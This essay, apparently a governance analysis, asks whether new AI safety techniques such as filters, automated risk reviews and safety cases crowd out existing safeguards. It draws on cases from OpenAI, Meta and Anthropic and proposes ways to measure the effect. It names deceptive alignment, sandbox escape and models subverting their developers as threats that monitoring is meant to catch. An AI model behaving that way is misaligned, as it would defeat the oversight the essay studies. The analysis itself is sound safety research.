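OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a looser provision. The company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This would be a good place to record that a decision depends on one filter. But the justification can lapse without obliging anyone to restore a particular safeguard. Even a firm condition for restoring a safeguard can fail if it relies only on measurements of what the new technique already covers, or if the reviewers who would be needed again have taken other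 jobs.

### What the indicators can establish

The case for replacement is strong when the first three indicators are all present: the developer had the technique or expected to have it, gave it as the reason for cutting a safeguard, and took staff or time from something else. Even then, the developer might have made the cut anyway, and ruling that out requires a comparison with developers that did not adopt the technique.

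None of this establishes that the risk rose. If a failure route is no longer covered, a protection has been lost, and testing both arrangements on the same cases can show how much difference that makes. The lack of such a test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the developer made the change without knowing its effect. Whether the risk rose also depends on the baseline. In the table below, "raised the risk" means compared with keeping the other safeguard and adding the new technique.

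| | Therac-25 | Meta's risk reviews | ChatGPT age check | ASL-3 activation | Isolation in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Software checks replaced interlocks in one design | Automation expanded in spring 2025, job cuts followed in October | Looser rule announced three months before the check | Filter and security added together; insider rule narrowed a week before | Reasoning monitors absent throughout |
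| Reason given | AECL's own reason unknown | Automation was more accurate, so fewer roles needed | New tools made it safe to relax rules | Model might help make weapons; reason for narrowing unknown | Other work seemed riskier; executives reportedly cited release dates |
| Resources for other safeguards | Unknown | Over 100 jobs reportedly cut; budget unknown | Unknown | Over 100 security controls; spending unknown | Unknown for these tests |
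| Routes covered | Same overdoses as the interlocks | Same risks, if the questionnaire reveals them | Minors' access, but not dependence or illegal content | Weapons misuse, but not theft | Escape, but not misbehaviour inside the sandbox |
| Tested before the cut | Apparently very little | Unknown | Error rate reported; comparison with the ban unknown | Filter tested, but no cut linked to it | Unknown |
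| Fail in different cases | Yes, for one known fault | Unknown | Probably | Yes for theft; unknown among misuse safeguards | Probably |
| Safe if the technique failed | No | Unknown | Not for teenagers mistaken for adults | Partly | No in July |
| Condition for return | None known | None published | None known | Unknown for the insider rule | None known in July |
| **Did replacement happen?** | Yes | Yes | Planned, then shelved | No sign that the filter replaced anything | Unknown |
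| **Did it raise the risk?** | Yes | Unknown | Not for erotica, which never launched; the plan probably would have for teenagers | Filter probably lowered it; effect of narrowing unknown | Lack of monitoring probably did |

### The two hardest verdicts

It is unclear whether replacement happened at all in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has said that it concentrated its monitoring on work it considered riskier. The alternative explanation is that it trusted the sandbox. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, adds a further explanation, which is pressure to release models on time. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly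 as possible to meet the release schedule. According to the employees, no extra protections followed.

On this account, haste explains the missing monitors better than trust in isolation does. Frenkel and colleagues also report that independent researchers found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded them. A sandbox for model tests could not have reassured anyone about those flaws, so the flaws suggest a general neglect of security.

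But haste doesn't rule out replacement. Executives in a hurry still choose which safeguards to skip, and they may have chosen monitoring because the tests were isolated. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have monitored the tests if it had known that the sandbox was weak. The reported reply was about the schedule, so it doesn't answer that question. The verdict therefore remains "unknown", although the emails make it less likely that trust in the sandbox was the main cause. The employees are anonymous, and the company's own records could still change this assessment.

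Meta's compliance chief said the company needed fewer people because of automation, so replacement is fairly clear, but nobody outside Meta knows how it affected the risk. The automated process may miss dangers that experts would have found, or catch some that they overlooked among many routine forms.

Meta could find out by asking experts to review a random sample of projects without seeing the AI's answers. Suppose that in 1,000 projects the experts find 8 serious risks and the AI finds 6, with 4 found by both. The experts caught 4 of the AI's 6, or two-thirds. If they catch two-thirds of all serious risks, there are about 12 in the sample, of which the experts missed 4 and the AI missed 6. Replacing the experts with the AI would then raise the number of missed risks from 4 to 6, while using both would lower it to 2.

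This estimate assumes that the risks the AI misses are no harder for experts to find than the ones it catches. If a product team leaves a danger out of its paperwork, the AI and the experts may both miss it, and the true total would be higher than 12. Even so, the exercise would be far more informative about the change than the number of reviews or the speed of the new process.

### Testing whether the technique caused the cut

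A developer that adopts a filter and then spends less on other safeguards might have cut that spending anyway. One way to check is to compare its change in spending on those safeguards with the change at developers that did not adopt the filter. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

Suppose the adopter's spending on other safeguards falls by 10% over two years, while the other developers' spending rises by 20%. If the adopter's spending would otherwise have risen by 20% too, the filter reduced it by 30 percentage points, three times the drop shown in its own accounts. If the other developers had also cut their spending by 10%, the estimated effect would be zero, and something that affected every developer, such as competition, would be a more likely cause of the cuts.

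The comparison depends on whether the adopter's spending would have followed the other developers' without the filter. Developers don't adopt filters at random. A cautious company may adopt one early and also hire more security staff, which would hide any crowding out of other safeguards. A company short of money may adopt one as part of a savings plan, which would make the filter appear to have caused cuts that were coming anyway. Spending data from several earlier years would help show whether the two groups were already moving apart, which would make them a poor comparison.

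If managers cut a review team while the filter is still under development, a comparison of safeguards before and after the filter's launch will count that cut in the "before" period and make the later drop look smaller. The researcher should therefore start the "after" period when the company began planning around the filter.

Developers also influence one another. If one company's filter prompts a rival to loosen its rules to keep customers, the filter has changed the comparison group, and the estimate is too small. If a serious incident at one laboratory leads the whole industry to spend more on safety, the estimate may be too large or too small, depending on which developers react most.

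Finally, there are few leading developers to compare. If one of six companies adopted the filter, it would have the largest fall in spending one time in six by chance. If three adopted it, they would have the three largest falls one time in 20 by chance. Once every developer has a similar filter, there is no comparison group.

Comparisons inside a single company may be more practical. Meta, for instance, made an exception for the European Union when it automated its risk reviews. A researcher with access could compare how many people reviewed products for the EU and for other markets before and after the change. This comparison would understate the effect if automation also reduced human review in Europe.

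All of these comparisons measure effort. A 30-point fall in spending could be a sensible saving or could leave a dangerous gap, and only the indicators of risk can show which.

### The figures that are missing

Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published the percentage of extra computing that their classifiers or monitoring require. But OpenAI did not say how much computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total added or track it from year to year.

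Other statements give a direction without an amount. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was increasing the computing it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, but the article gives no figure. OpenAI wrote in November that it monitors its most advanced models in "most" internal and external settings, including all internal use with tools. The parts of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on assessing and reducing risk describe procedures but give no staff numbers or budgets. Meta has disclosed roughly how many risk reviews it conducts, but not how many an expert checks.

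None of these figures measures how much effort companies put into each safeguard before and after adopting a new technique. Companies are also more willing to announce an increase than a cut, so anyone relying on announcements will overestimate how often new techniques add to existing safeguards rather than replace them.

Published budgets would need common definitions, because one company may count a sandbox as safety spending and another as ordinary computing. OpenAI faces a similar problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it has proposed as part of a common yardstick for capability. Its chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).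 Developers also lack information about each other's practices. OpenAI says it paused training, even though this hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

A first attempt would need only a few yearly figures: the staff and computing assigned to each main safeguard, the weeks of testing before each release, and the share of model runs that are monitored. The last two reveal little about a company's finances and are easier to define than a safety budget.

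### What a safety case can reveal

Without such figures, a safety case is another way to detect replacement if it states what each safeguard contributes. Feakins and colleagues compare safety cases in established industries with those proposed for advanced AI. In established industries, engineers develop the safety case throughout a system's life, from early design to retirement. The AI versions have mostly focused on the decision to release a finished model, and their evidence of safety is that tests have not found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues note that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they pass tests without crashing.

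A safety case written just before release starts from the safeguards that exist by then, so a safeguard that the developer scrapped a year earlier, or never built, leaves no visible gap in the case. A record kept from the beginning would show that the developer had considered the safeguard and why it decided not to use it. This difference matters for identifying replacement, although Feakins and colleagues do not discuss it.

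Their worked example begins with the claim that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each hazard has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control needs its own evidence. The developer also documents the residual risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or pay for more protection.

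A developer can drop a safeguard and still report fewer successful harmful requests than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 requests for help with weapons. Its training stops 900, a filter stops 95 of the other 100, and monitoring catches half of the last 5 in time, so 2.5 succeed on average. The developer then installs a better filter that lets only 2 of the 100 through. If it dropped the monitoring, 2 requests would succeed instead of 2.5.

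The change looks harmless only if that hazard is considered alone, because the monitoring is also listed under deceptive alignment, where a filter for weapons requests does not help. If the developer deletes the monitoring there, a claim loses its evidence, and the risk owner has to find other evidence for it or openly accept the risk.

Whether a developer must justify dropping a safeguard also depends on the rule for accepting risk. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner may stop reducing a risk when doing more would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Keeping the monitoring in the example would reduce successful requests from 2 to 1, so the developer would have to justify dropping it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead allows the company to deploy a model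 if the residual risk is within acceptable levels, with a safety margin. Under that test, if 2.5 successful requests were acceptable, then 2 are too, and the developer can drop the monitoring on that route without further justification.

### OpenAI's position on training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something close to safety cases for an earlier stage, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

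The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed protections centre on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include manually checking training data, having versions of the model still in training attack the sandbox, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. Treating alignment training, containment and monitoring separately makes it possible to ask what each contributes and what would happen without it. If OpenAI had needed such a document before the July tests, it would have had to record that it was not monitoring the models' reasoning, and why.

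That would have required broader guidelines, though, because these cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. A developer could cite a strong safety case for training to justify loosening a safeguard on the released product, and the training document would not record the loss. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to splitting safety cases by stage because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI says it relies on different layers at different stages and requires a safety review before a model advances, but those reviews would reveal replacement only if they tracked each safeguard from one stage to the next.

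The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough but thought that implementing it fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today".

### When the document becomes the safeguard

A safety case can itself become the one thing everybody trusts. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They take the idea from the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 had the same flaw, because it gave precise probabilities but left out programming errors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

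OpenAI's guidelines require several senior managers to review each case, to prevent rubber-stamping. Any of them can veto the training run, and those in charge of the run answer for the case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a flaw and worked independently, they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if all three rely on the same document and it omits the flaw, having more reviewers may not make the flaw more likely to be caught.

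Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety comes from using the method badly. In a proper safety case, engineers collect evidence about risk throughout development and keep revising the case after release, which should give Greenblatt much of what he wants. This is a good answer to the claim that safety cases must end in complacency, but it is less reassuring about companies with a deadline, because a developer can keep the document up to date and still ignore what it implies. Rules that take effect without a further decision help with this. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for example, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

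Independent checks are the other part of the reply. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is about whether monitoring would still work if alignment failed, so checking it separately guards against each safeguard looking sound only because of the other.

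Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Wider access would matter most for identifying safeguards that were never built, because these may be missing from both the safety case and the records OpenAI chooses to share.
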